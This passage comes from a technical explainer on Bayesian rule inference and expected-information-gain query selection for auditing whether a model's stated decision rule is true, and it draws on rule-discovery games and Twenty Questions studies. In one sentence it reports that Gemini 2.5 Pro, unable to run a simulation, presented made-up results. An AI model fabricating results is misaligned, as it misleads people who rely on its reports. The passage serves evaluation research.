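The calculation so far assumes a fixed list. But new outputs may make every rule on it improbable, and the tester will then want to revise the rules as well as score them. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, combine the two in a procedure called LLM-SMC-S. The last part of the name stands for "sequential Monte Carlo sampler", a statistical method that represents a posterior by a small pool of samples and updates the pool as data arrive. Here the samples are rules. After each new output, the procedure works as follows:

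1. It scores every rule in the pool on all the outputs so far.
2. It sends the rules that fit worst to a proposer (GPT-4 Turbo), which suggests small changes in light of the new output, such as adding a condition or replacing one colour with another. It leaves the best rules alone.
3. It draws a new pool from the old rules and the revisions.
4. It gives each rule in the new pool a weight, based on its prior and its likelihood.
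5. It resamples, drawing rules at random in proportion to their weights, so that probable rules get several copies and improbable ones tend to disappear.

In one run on Zendo, the rule "There must be a blue block" stayed in the pool for a while, partly because shorter rules had higher priors. Then a scene in which a blue block touched a green one turned out to break the hidden rule, and the proposer changed the candidate rule to "There must be a blue block touching a red block".

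The general formula for the weights corrects for how likely step 3 was to draw each rule and for how the old pool was weighted. With the paper's settings, these corrections are the same for every rule in a given round and cancel out. Each rule is then weighted by its prior times the likelihood of all the outputs, so the procedure amounts to applying Bayes' rule to the rules in the pool.

The researchers prove that if the old pool represents the old posterior correctly on average, the new pool does the same for the new posterior. The proof requires step 3 to have some chance of drawing every possible rule. In practice, step 3 draws only from the old rules and the proposer's revisions, so the guarantee doesn't cover rules the proposer never suggests.

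Resampling can also drop the stated rule, which is the one the audit is about. With the posteriors in the table above and a pool of ten, rule A has a probability of 0.08 on each draw, so it has a 0.92^10 = 43% chance of disappearing in a single round of resampling. If there are only five rules, the tester can keep them all, but with a larger pool it makes sense to exempt the stated rule from resampling.

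Zhang and colleagues illustrate why the weights matter with a task whose hidden rule labels a number 1 if the sum of its digits is even. They ran an existing method that produces a single rule five times independently. The best of the five rules predicted every new label correctly, but an equal vote among all five averaged only 67.2% accuracy, because the wrong rules outvoted the right ones. A version of their own method that weighted the rules by likelihood reached 100% every time.

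### Results on rule-discovery games

Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues tested LLM-SMC-S on two games. In their text version of Zendo, the player starts with one scene that obeys the hidden rule, builds seven more, and then judges whether each of eight new scenes obeys the rule, as half of them do. In ActiveACRE, certain objects make a machine produce a sound. The player learns that eight objects together trigger the sound, tries seven other combinations, and then predicts the result for every combination of the eight.

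The comparison methods included a language model that played the game directly, reasoning in text before each move. They also included batch methods, which proposed rules from all the outputs at once instead of revising a pool of rules. One batch method also refined its best rule if no proposed rule fitted all the outputs.

| Method | Rules | Zendo score out of 8 | ActiveACRE tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
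| LLM-SMC-S | hard | 6.55 | 35% |
| Batch with refinement | hard | 6.18 | 15% |
| Batch | hard | 6.01 | 10% |
| LLM-SMC-S | fuzzy | 5.35 | 15% |
| People | – | 5.26 | – |
| Language model playing directly | – | 4.60 | 0% |
| Batch | fuzzy | 4.57 | 0% |

Guessing would score 4 on Zendo, so the language model on its own did little better than chance. LLM-SMC-S with hard rules did best on both games and beat the human average on Zendo. Its lead over the batch methods is less certain. There were 20 ActiveACRE tasks, so 35% against 15% means seven solved instead of three. On Zendo, the lead disappeared when each method could call the proposer only once per round, for a batch of 15 rules. The prompts also differed. The LLM-SMC-S prompt included an instruction to start with simple rules, which was left out for the batch methods, since they have no later chance to make such rules more complex.

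The difference between hard and fuzzy rules is larger than the difference between pool and batch methods. The hidden rules had no exceptions and the feedback was always correct, so the hard version's assumption was true. The fuzzy version expected a scene that satisfied the rule to succeed only about 70% of the time, and one that didn't to fail about 90% of the time. Those rates gave reliable evidence too little weight. In the complaint example, they would have made the contrary answer reduce rule A only to 0.20, instead of 0.08. A tester can't count on an audited model being as reliable as the feedback in these games, but a small error rate, estimated from repeated queries and varied wordings, seems a better default than assuming no errors or using the fuzzy version's rates.

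The researchers were mainly interested in how people learn, and the fuzzy version matched people better. They compared accuracy on each rule, separately for scenes that did and didn't obey it. The fuzzy version explained 57% of the variation in people's accuracy, and the hard version explained 10%. People may have been allowing for exceptions even though there were none. In an audit, resembling people is not an advantage if it reduces accuracy.

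The same distinction applies to the 2026 successor, which pairs English and Python rules. Piriyakulkij and colleagues let its proposer see the whole pool when revising it. For tasks with numbers and lists, they also assumed that each example had a 1% chance of being mislabeled. They compared people's progress from example to example with three computer models on 100 of the list tasks, and the successor matched it most closely on 70. The match with people's average accuracy got worse when they proposed rules from all the examples at once instead of in sequence.

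One of their findings, that the order of examples affects which rule people infer, should worry a tester. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to conclude that the category is "numbers around 30", and they keep that rule even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the exception. The successor reproduced both effects. When the researchers cut its pool from 70 rules to 20, it also reproduced the stronger effect seen in people who were memorising other numbers at the same time.

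When the likelihoods multiply, exact use of Bayes' rule gives the same scores whatever order the outputs come in. With a small pool of candidate rules, however, the early outputs influence which rules enter the pool and which are kept for revision. The tester should therefore run the procedure again with the outputs in a different order. If a different rule scores highest, the pool is too small or the proposer keeps proposing variants of its first rules.

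### Why not put all the answers in a prompt?

It would be much simpler to paste every past input and output into a language model's prompt and ask which rule is most probable, but the model may weigh this evidence incorrectly, and the resulting errors can be serious.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, had language models play Twenty Questions, in which the player identifies a hidden item by asking yes-or-no questions. Their system discards guesses that contradict earlier answers. When they relied instead on whatever guesses the model produced with the earlier answers in its prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%. The guesses often contradicted past answers, and the model became too confident too early. Both problems grew as the record got longer. (The change also removed steps that kept the guesses varied, so contradictions may not account for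 the whole drop.)

Another mistake is to ignore the prior. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a test in which a model started with a strong belief in a hypothesis and then received 25 facts in favour of it and 25 against. Such balanced evidence shouldn't change a strong belief much. When the prompt simply listed the facts, the model's probability fell to 0.51, as if it had never had a prior. An explicit Bayesian update gave 0.74. In an audit, the same mistake would be to forget that the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" was implausible before any answers came in.

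The size of each update is also unreliable. In *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), models were shown 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next one after each flip. If all biases are equally probable at the start, the correct probability of heads after *t* flips with *h* heads is (1 + *h*)/(2 + *t*). The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while those of larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1. The smaller models could also give noticeably different estimates depending on whether they received the flips one at a time or all together.

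Telling the model to use Bayes' rule does not reliably fix the problem. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models approximate Bayesian updating fairly well by default, but all the models still deviated from it even when the prompt told them to follow it. Some evidence suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, among models not yet trained to follow instructions, larger and more capable ones update more consistently with the theorem.

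In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) give the best evidence in favour of prompting. They invented protein classes and gave models the priors, the exact probabilities of each measurement, and the results. In one example, the correct posteriors for the two leading classes were 0.967 and 0.033. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to answer immediately, but it gave the correct figures when it could reason first. Across the models they tested, the final success rate without reasoning was at least 30% lower than that of an exact Bayesian procedure that also chose its own experiments.

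Reasoning alone was not enough when the likelihoods had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning correctly called for a simulation, but the model couldn't run one and reported made-up results. It assigned a probability of 85% to a class whose correct probability was about 26%. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python, it wrote a correct simulation, and its probability for every class was within about one percentage point of the correct value.

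So prompting is mostly a problem when the tester asks for a verdict without a calculation. A current model that can reason and run code may well be able to do the updating. But Filbry and colleagues supplied the list of protein classes and all the relevant probabilities, and in an audit the list of candidates and the probabilities are the hard parts. The tester should also keep the figures in a table outside the conversation. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the cases for almost every model and type of test, although the newer models were mostly consistent within a single conversation. With a table, anyone who doubts the 10% error rate or the prior of 0.4 for rule A can change the number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

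## Choosing the test input that separates the rules best

In the complaint example, the candidate rules disagree on six of the eight kinds of message. Any of the six could be the next test, so the tester needs a way to rank them. The usual score is expected information gain (EIG). Lindley (1956) derived it from Claude Shannon's information theory in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, for experiments meant to produce knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions.

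### Expected information gain

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a set of candidate rules *r*, it is

H(rule) = −Σ P(*r*) log₂ P(*r*),

in bits. The entropy is zero when one rule is certain, and log₂ *N* when *N* rules are equally probable. With the priors 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, it comes to 2.12 bits, not far below the maximum of 2.32 for five rules.

An answer from the audited model changes the probabilities and therefore the entropy. The tester doesn't know the answer in advance, so they average over the possible answers *y* to the input *x*, weighting each by how probable it is on current beliefs:

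EIG(*x*) = H(rule) − Σ P(*y* | *x*) H(rule | *x*, *y*).

Rules A and D, which have a combined probability of 0.5, predict that the model will escalate the short message that reports a hazard and mentions no child. At a 10% error rate, the probability of escalation is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the model escalates, the probability of rule A rises to 0.72 and the entropy falls to 1.27 bits. If it doesn't, the entropy falls only to 1.91 bits. The average is 1.59 bits, so the expected gain is 2.12 − 1.59 = 0.53 bits. The model did not escalate, so the tester got the less informative answer. A single answer can increase the entropy by casting doubt on a rule that seemed almost certain, but the expected gain is never negative.

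This form of the calculation needs a new set of posteriors for every possible answer to every possible input. A second form avoids that. Bayes' rule says that

P(*r* | *x*, *y*) / P(*r*) = P(*y* | *x*, *r*) / P(*y* | *x*).

EIG is the average logarithm of the left-hand side over rules and answers, so it is also the average logarithm of the right-hand side, which works out as

EIG(*x*) = H(answer | *x*) − Σ P(*r*) H(answer | *x*, *r*).

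The first term is the tester's uncertainty about what the model will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the tester knew the rule. A good test input therefore has an answer that the tester can't predict now but could predict if they knew the rule. For the short hazard message, the first term is 1 bit. The second is 0.47 bits, because knowing the rule would still leave a 10% chance of the other answer. The difference is 0.53 bits, as before.

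Picking the input whose answer is hardest to predict ignores the second term, which is an easy mistake to make. Choudhury and colleagues give an example from a game of Twenty Questions about a famous person. "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the player knew who the person was, so the expected information gain is 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, but the gain is only 0.01 because knowing who the person is hardly helps predict the answer, leaving 0.88 bits of entropy.

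The message about a kettle that gets very hot has the same defect. If the audited model has a 50% chance of counting a hot kettle as a hazard, rules A and D give "escalate" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the expected gain falls from 0.53 to 0.15 bits.

When the list of rules is long, the tester can draw a sample of rules from the posterior and average both terms over it. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues do this for yes-or-no questions in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). Rainforth, Foster and colleagues explain in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) that the calculation gets much harder when there are many possible answers, because the probability of each answer then needs its own estimate. If the audited model writes free text, the tester will usually want to sort its outputs into a few categories first.

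### Splitting the probability in half

If the rules are hard, knowing the rule fixes the answer, and the second term is zero. Only the entropy of the predicted label is left. If the rules that predict "escalate" have a total probability of *q*, then

EIG = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at *q* = 0.5. It is 0.88 bits when *q* is 0.3 or 0.7, 0.72 at 0.2 or 0.8, and 0.47 at 0.1 or 0.9. The best input is therefore the one that splits the probability most nearly in half, regardless of how many rules are on each side. Two rules can balance three, as A and D do against B, C and E.

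A series of *k* yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2^*k* ways. To identify any one of *N* rules, the tester needs a different series for each, so *k* must be at least log₂ *N*. The average number of queries also has a lower limit, the entropy of the rules' probabilities, which is log₂ *N* when the rules are equally likely. In the complaint example with hard rules, this limit is 2.12, and a tester who always takes the best split needs 2.3 queries on average. No other order of queries does better with the messages available.

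The same arithmetic shows why a short list and an uneven prior are so useful. Sixty-four rules over the three features fit the two outputs the tester started with. If all 64 were equally likely, the limit would be log₂ 64 = 6 queries. Every untried kind of message would split the rules 32 to 32, and the tester would have to try all six kinds, so choosing the order carefully would save no queries. Careful selection helps only when the tester has reason to think some rules are more likely than others.

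Sometimes the limit is out of reach because no available input splits the rules evenly. Suppose 16 rules each say that the model escalates if a message contains one particular word. A message with one of the words tests one rule and provides 0.34 bits, and at that rate the tester may need 15 queries. A message with eight of the words provides a full bit, so four such messages are enough. Using fewer queries this way depends on the audited model treating a message with eight suspicious words as it would treat a normal one.

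Noise further limits how much a yes-or-no query can reveal. If the model gives the unexpected answer 10% of the time under every rule, a query can provide at most 0.53 bits, compared with 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate and 0.92 at 1%. Removing six bits of uncertainty would therefore take at least 11 queries on average at a 10% error rate, instead of six without noise.

### The complaint example with 10% noise

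When the rules that predict "escalate" have a total probability of *q*, the model escalates with probability 0.1 + 0.8*q*. The expected gain is the entropy of the model's answer minus 0.47 bits. The table gives the gain for all eight kinds of message, before any test and after the model did not escalate the short message with a hazard and no child.

| Message | Rules that predict "escalate" | Gain before any test | Gain after the first answer |
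|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard only, short | A, D | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Child only, short | B, D | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Hazard and child, short | A, B, C, D | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Neither, long | E | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Hazard, no child, long | A, D, E | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Child, no hazard, long | B, D, E | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Hazard and child, long | all | 0 | 0 |
| Neither, short | none | 0 | 0 |

The long message with a child and no hazard is as good a first query as the short one with a hazard, because it also gives an even split, separating B, D and E from A and C.

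After the first answer, the best message to send next is the long one with a hazard and no child, because rules A, D and E now have a combined probability of 0.46. Repeating the first message would gain only 0.21 bits, because the rules that predict "escalate" now have a combined probability of 0.10 and the tester already expects the answer.

Four messages now score between 0.49 and 0.53 bits. The priors and the error rate are too uncertain for a difference of 0.04 bits to be meaningful, so the tester may as well choose whichever of the four they can write most clearly. The table is more useful for avoiding bad queries, such as another long complaint from the company's files about an injured child.

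### Committees, binary search and BALD

To compute EIG, the tester needs a probability for every rule. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed a method for learners who can only draw rules at random from the consistent set. The learner draws an even number of rules, called the committee, and looks for an input on which half of them give one output and half give the other. As the committee grows, its split gets closer to the true division of the probability, and the method approaches exact halving.

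Their simplest illustration is a guessing game with a hidden number between 0 and 1. The learner guesses a number and is told whether it is too high or too low. An auditor would face the same problem in working out how many words count as "long" under rule E. If the guesses are random, more and more of them fall outside the interval known to contain the hidden number, and the learner gains nothing from those. After ten random guesses, the interval still averages a sixth of the original range, compared with 1/1,024 after ten guesses that each cut it in half.

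Even a committee of two can choose useful inputs. In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved that prediction error shrinks exponentially with the number of queries if the information gain from a two-member committee's queries never falls below some positive amount. The benefit may take time to appear, though. In Seung and colleagues' simulations with a simple type of classifier, inputs chosen by a two-member committee were hardly better than random ones at first but did better later.

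A committee suits a tester who has a pool of plausible rules but doesn't trust the probabilities assigned to them. If the tester screens random messages until one splits the committee, the search takes longer as the remaining rules come to agree on almost everything. The extra time matters little when the rules are code, since the screening doesn't involve the audited model. Noise is also a problem. Seung and colleagues assumed that the target followed one of the candidate rules exactly. If committee members guess when an answer is uncertain, the question about thrash metal will split them as well as any other.

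Generalised binary search is the halving strategy for a learner who knows the probability of each rule. It chooses the input that divides the total probability most evenly, then discards every rule that the answer contradicts. With hard rules, it makes the same choices as EIG without needing logarithms, so it is the natural method for an audited model whose answers never vary. With noise, a single wrong answer would permanently discard the right rule. The tester could send each message five times and take the majority answer, but at a 10% error rate those five queries would yield at most 0.93 bits. Five different messages, scored in a way that accounts for the noise, could yield up to 2.65 bits.

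According to Rainforth and colleagues, EIG about a model's parameters is usually called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) in machine learning, where it is typically computed for each item in a fixed pool of unlabelled data. A tester who scores a folder of real complaints by EIG and sends the highest-scoring one is doing the same thing with rules in place of parameters. Because BALD subtracts the second term, it isn't misled, as a plain vote can be, by inputs whose answers would be uncertain under any rule.

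### When the tester doesn't need the whole rule

Expected information gain (EIG) about the rule gives equal weight to every distinction between rules, including those that don't matter for the question being asked. If the company only wants to know whether the stated rule is right, it doesn't need to know whether a model with a wrong explanation actually follows rule B or rule E.

Rainforth and colleagues point out that the target of EIG can be almost any quantity. To aim it at the question "is it rule A?", the tester merges the other four rules into one alternative and recalculates. Before any test, the short message with a hazard and no child is still one of the two best, at 0.34 bits. After the first answer, the ranking changes completely:

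| Message | Gain about the full rule | Gain about "is it rule A?" |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard only, short (a repeat) | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Child, no hazard, long | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Hazard, no child, long | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Each of the other three | 0.49–0.50 | 0.03 |

The repeat was the least useful of the six for finding the full rule, but it is now clearly the best. Nearly all the rules that could replace A predict "do not escalate" for that message, so it separates A from them, whereas the long hazard message mostly separates those rules from one another. The repeat should be a different message of the same kind, in case the model consistently treats the original message as an exception.

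A third possible target is the model's future outputs. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, measure the information that data give about a parameter separately from the information they give about predictions. The difference matters when two rules rarely disagree in practice. If almost every complaint that mentions a child is long and almost every other complaint is short, rules B and E predict the same outputs for nearly all of the company's mail. A tester who wants accurate predictions doesn't need to tell those two rules apart. But a short message about a child in danger could be very rare and still be the one the company most needs to get right, so the tester should weight future messages by importance as well as frequency.

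A tester who has a definite decision to make, such as whether to keep using the model, can assign a loss to each mistake and choose the query that most reduces the expected loss. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts that Lindley later fitted his measure into a general theory of this kind, in which information is one possible measure of usefulness. Under a loss-based criterion, an answer that couldn't change the decision has no value. This saves queries at the end of an audit, but someone has to specify the losses. EIG about the full rule is still the better choice at the start, when the tester doesn't yet know which distinctions will matter.

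### Looking one step ahead

Taking the best query each round is a greedy strategy. Rainforth and colleagues call it subtly sub-optimal because it ignores how each query affects what later queries can achieve. The resulting loss is bounded only under certain conditions.

Suppose we score a strategy by the total prior probability of the rules it has eliminated. The first condition is that an extra query never lowers the expected score. The second, called adaptive submodularity, is that the expected benefit of any given query never grows as answers to other queries come in. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) is named after this condition.

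Hard rules satisfy both conditions. Let *a* be the prior probability of the remaining rules that predict "escalate" for some message, and *b* that of the remaining rules that predict the opposite. The model escalates with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), which eliminates *b*. Otherwise the answer eliminates *a*. The expected amount eliminated is therefore

2*ab*/(*a* + *b*).

Answers to other queries can only remove rules, which makes *a* or *b* smaller and therefore makes the expression smaller. For a given total, the expression is largest when *a* equals *b*, so a greedy tester who uses this score picks the same inputs as one who uses EIG.

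When both conditions hold, *k* greedy queries eliminate on average at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best strategy could eliminate with *k* queries. At any stage, following the best strategy for *k* more queries would at least close the gap between the greedy score and the best one. Since no query becomes more valuable as answers arrive, some single query must be expected to close at least 1/*k* of the gap now, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After *k* greedy queries, the gap is therefore on average at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of its original size, a fraction that is always less than 1/*e*.

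A tester who wants to identify the rule outright will care more about the number of queries, for which the known guarantee is looser. In the worst case, greedy halving may need several times as many queries on average as the best strategy, and the multiple can grow with the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest prior. In the hard version of the complaint example, though, greedy selection does as well as the best strategy.

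The guarantee doesn't carry over to EIG with noisy answers, because the second condition can fail. In the complaint table, the gain from the short message with only a child rose from 0.46 to 0.50 bits after the first answer, and the gains from three other messages also rose.

Greedy selection can fail completely when the target is narrower than the full rule. Suppose a tester only wants to know whether the model treats men and women alike, and plans to send the same complaint once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Before the test, each version has an even chance of being escalated, and seeing one result doesn't help predict whether the other will match. Each message alone therefore provides zero bits of information about the tester's question, so a greedy tester would send neither, even though the two together would answer it if the model's answers are reliable. Scoring the pair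 as a single query fixes this.

The same problem arises when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose the company will keep the model only if the probability that it escalates every hazard, as it would under rule A or rule D, is at least 0.80. After the first answer, the combined probability of these two rules is 0.10. The answer to one more short hazard message can raise it to at most 0.50, which is too low to change the decision. Two escalations in a row would raise it to 0.90, and the company would keep the model.

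With eight kinds of message, a tester can easily check all the pairs. Looking further ahead soon takes a lot of computation, because every additional step multiplies the number of sequences. Rainforth and colleagues describe an alternative called deep adaptive design. Before the real experiment starts, a neural network is trained on simulated ones to choose each query based on the record so far, with the aim of maximizing the total information from the whole series. These networks have outperformed greedy selection in several studies, although part of their advantage may come from avoiding errors in the step-by-step updating. Hartmann and colleagues train a language model to ask questions, using a reward that combines the EIG of its next question with success over three turns. Either kind of training is a lot of work for one audit, but it could be worthwhile for a team that audits many models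 against similar lists of rules.

### Costs and batches

Some queries take more money or time than others, because a provider may charge by length or a person may have to write each long message by hand. A simple adjustment is to divide the gain by the money or time the query takes. After the first answer in the complaint example, the long message with a hazard gains 0.53 bits and the short message with a child gains 0.50. If the long message costs twice as much, the gains per unit of cost are 0.26 and 0.50 bits, which makes the short message a much better choice.

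Ranking queries by bits gained per unit of budget can mislead when the budget is nearly gone. With ten units left, a query that gains 0.1 bits and uses one unit ranks above a query that gains 0.9 bits and uses all ten. But if the tester runs the smaller query first, too little budget remains for the larger one. Comparing complete ways of spending the remaining budget can avoid this.

Sometimes the tester has to send several messages at once, perhaps because the results come back overnight. *CO-BED* (2023) describes the standard approach, which is to choose the batch with the highest joint EIG. That batch may not contain the messages with the highest individual EIGs. Before any test in the complaint example, the two best single messages have an EIG of 0.53 bits each but only 0.95 together, because their answers give some of the same information. Pairing the short hazard message with the short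 child message, which has an EIG of just 0.46 alone, gives 0.97. Sending two short hazard messages gives 0.74.

If the tester can wait for the first answer before choosing the second message, the expected total rises to 1.01 bits, only slightly more than from sending both messages at once. Waiting normally helps more in longer series, where early answers can make whole groups of later queries pointless.

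### When the noise rate or the prior is wrong

A wrong error rate has a limited effect on the choice of query. If the same rate ε applies to every message and every rule, the model escalates with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*. Changing ε (below one half) moves every message's probability closer to or further from 0.5 but leaves the messages in the same order. In the complaint example, the first query is the same whether the error rate is 1% or 10%.

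Underestimating the noise does its harm after the answer comes in. A tester who assumes 1% noise would lower the probability of rule A from 0.4 to 0.008 instead of 0.08, and would then calculate that another short hazard message would provide only 0.06 bits of information instead of 0.21. If the model really follows rule A but strays from it one time in ten, the tester has a 10% chance of making this mistake on the first query. They would then spend the next few queries distinguishing B, C and E, all of which are wrong. Overestimating the noise is less harmful because it only wastes some queries.

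Moderate errors in the prior also do fairly little harm. If every rule starts at 0.2, the short hazard message is still among the best first queries, at 0.51 bits. Too much trust in the stated rule is more dangerous. If the tester starts with 0.9 for rule A and divides the rest among the rivals in the original proportions, the same two messages rank highest but gain only 0.18 bits each. A tester who skips queries that look unproductive might then not test the explanation.

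A missing rule is the most serious problem, because EIG measures only disagreement among the rules on the list. Rainforth and colleagues warn that under misspecification the procedure can keep choosing nearly identical queries. In their extreme example, the experimenter fits a straight line, and EIG always recommends testing at the two ends of the range, so the experimenter never finds out whether the true relationship bends in the middle. An auditor who assumed that the chance of escalation rises steadily with message length would have the same problem, because EIG would recommend only the shortest and longest messages.

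*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) protects against this by treating the choice of query as a game. The experimenter picks a way of choosing queries, and an imaginary opponent then picks the least helpful reality within a set distance of the experimenter's assumptions. The experimenter's best strategy includes a cautious update, which raises each likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. An α of 1 gives ordinary Bayes' rule, and as α approaches 0, every query appears uninformative. With α = 0.5, the first answer in the complaint example would multiply the odds by 3 instead of 9, leaving rule A at 0.20. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that the experimenter must choose α by judgement before seeing data, as with the prior. The cautious update makes a wrong likelihood less damaging, but it can't give any probability to a rule that isn't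 on the list.

The "none of these" candidate helps a little with that. Suppose the tester wonders whether formal writing matters and considers a long, formal complaint that reports a hazard and mentions a child. Rules A to E all predict "escalate", so with only those rules the message's EIG is zero. Adding "none of these" with a prior of 0.1, and equal odds on both answers for an untried kind of message, raises the EIG to 0.06 bits. That is still far below the EIG of the other messages, so a tester who always picks the highest would not send this one until late in the audit, if ever. It is safer to reserve a fixed share of queries, say one in five, for inputs chosen at random or for their variety, whatever their EIG.

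## Using a language model to propose test inputs

The complaint example has only eight kinds of message, so the tester can score all of them, but real inputs are far too numerous. A vocabulary of 1,000 words can form 10^60 twenty-word strings. Even the blocks, wedges and pyramids of *Playing ZendoWorld* can form about 10^18 scenes, and a computer that scored a million scenes a second would need more than 30,000 years to score them all.

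Usually, a language model proposes a short list of possible test inputs, and an explicit calculation of expected information gain (EIG) ranks them. The ranking requires no queries to the model being tested, because it uses only the candidate rules' predictions. However, it can only pick the best input on the list. If one proposal in ten separates the rules well, a list of 15 has a 79% chance of containing at least one such input, and a list of 30 has a 96% chance. These figures assume that the proposals are independent, but language models tend to repeat themselves.

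### How BED-LLM works

The best-documented system of this kind is BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues built for Twenty Questions and similar tasks. The candidates are the items that the hidden answer might be, and each round works as follows:

1. The language model sees the questions and answers so far and lists possible items in batches. The prompt encourages variety.
2. The system checks each item against the record. The model estimates how probable each past answer would be if the item were the right one, and the system rejects any item that makes a past answer too improbable. It also removes duplicates, keeps items from the previous round that still fit, and gives all the survivors equal probability.
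3. The model proposes a varied set of questions. In Twenty Questions it sees the surviving items and tries to divide them into roughly equal groups.
4. For each question, the system reads off the probability that the model gives to each answer under each item, and calculates the EIG.
5. The system asks the question with the highest EIG.
6. It adds the answer to the record and starts again. If only one item survives, it asks about that item directly.

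In the paper's example, the hidden person is a man born in the 20th century, and the surviving items include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. "Was this person born in Antarctica?" scores about zero because the answer is no for everyone on the list. "Was this person born in the 19th century?" also scores about zero, because the answer is already in the record. "Is this person an artist?" scores 0.15 bits, since it divides the list unevenly and the answer is debatable for some people. "Is this person European?", the question discussed earlier, scores highest, so the system asks it.

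An audit requires changes to steps 2, 3 and 4. The tester can't trust the audited model to say whether its rule mentions children, so step 3 has to produce messages instead of questions. In step 4, code or a judge has to predict what the model would do with each message under each rule. The tester should also replace the equal probabilities in step 2 with the posteriors, because equal probabilities discard the priors and a single stray answer can eliminate the right rule.

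Step 3 shows the model the surviving candidates, which Choudhury and colleagues found worked well for separate items but less well for complex descriptions that overlap. Candidate rules in an audit overlap heavily, so it makes sense to request some messages without showing the proposer the rules.

BED-LLM needs another adjustment when the tester only wants to know whether the stated rule is right. It predicts answers without looking at earlier ones, because knowing the item is enough to answer the question. But knowing only that rule A is wrong isn't enough to predict anything about a message until the earlier answers have shown which rival rules are still plausible. The tester therefore has to keep the rivals separate in the calculation, even if the final question groups them together.

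### What each part contributes

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points compared with prompting the model directly for its next question. It more than doubled the rate in over half of the set-ups and never lowered it.

The researchers also changed or removed parts of the system one at a time. The table averages the success rates over the 18 combinations of model and category. (BED-LLM's lead over direct prompting comes to about 40 points here, presumably because the 37.4 also covers games in which a different model gave the answers.)

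| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 71% |
| BED-LLM, but choosing the question whose answer is hardest to predict | 58% |
| Choosing the question that splits the items most evenly | 55% |
| BED-LLM, but measuring uncertainty about items instead of answers | 42% |
| Direct prompting, with reasoning before each question | 40% |
| BED-LLM, but letting the model pick from the list of questions | 39% |
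| Direct prompting | 30% |
| BED-LLM, but without the check against past answers | 27% |

The 39% result is the best argument for an explicit calculation. The model saw the same kind of list of candidate questions and only had to choose the most informative one, but it scored 32 points lower than the calculation. Proposing good questions and recognising the best of them seem to be separate skills, and these models were much worse at the second.

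The last row shows that GPT-4o's collapse on animals was not unusual. Without the check in step 2, the system still maximised EIG but did slightly worse on average than direct prompting. Using questions to separate candidates is wasteful if most of them already contradict the record.

The version that scored 42% did the calculation in the opposite direction. For each possible answer, it used the model to estimate which items would then be likely, and measured the remaining uncertainty. This relies on the model's probabilities over a huge set of possible items, whereas BED-LLM relies only on its probabilities for "yes" and "no". The same reasoning applies to an audit, where the rules are complicated descriptions and the output is often a single word.

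In a second task, the system could ask five multiple-choice questions to learn a simulated user's taste in films. Choosing the question whose answer was hardest to predict now gave no improvement over direct prompting. Choosing questions by the full EIG led to somewhat better recommendations, most clearly when a model from a different family played the user. That is encouraging for audits, since the proposer and the audited model will often be different models.

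All of these models are old, and the gain is not guaranteed. When Hartmann and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it did worse than direct prompting on animals.

### Training a model to choose queries directly

BED-LLM is also slow. In each round, the rebuilt version considered up to 15 items and 15 questions, so it computed up to 225 sets of answer probabilities before asking a question. Games took 25 to 36 times as long as with the plain model.

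Hartmann and colleagues avoid this by doing the calculation during training, which their title calls "amortising". They train their proposer on Twenty Questions, using 1,000 items in 20 categories. In addition to the reward for EIG, a correct guess adds 5 points and any other question subtracts 1. The untrained model rarely guessed, so the first half of training rewarded only guessing, not EIG. After training, the model writes one question per turn with no list and no calculation.

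On two categories left out of training, the 7-billion-parameter version succeeded more than twice as often as the untrained model, and it beat BED-LLM on one of them. The 14-billion-parameter version gained only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

The training also transferred somewhat to a medical test, in which the model questions a simulated patient before choosing an answer. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the share of cases in which it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy hardly changed, and it committed to wrong answers slightly more often. The experiments have not yet separated the effect of the EIG reward from that of the reward for guessing, so some of the gain may come from guessing earlier.

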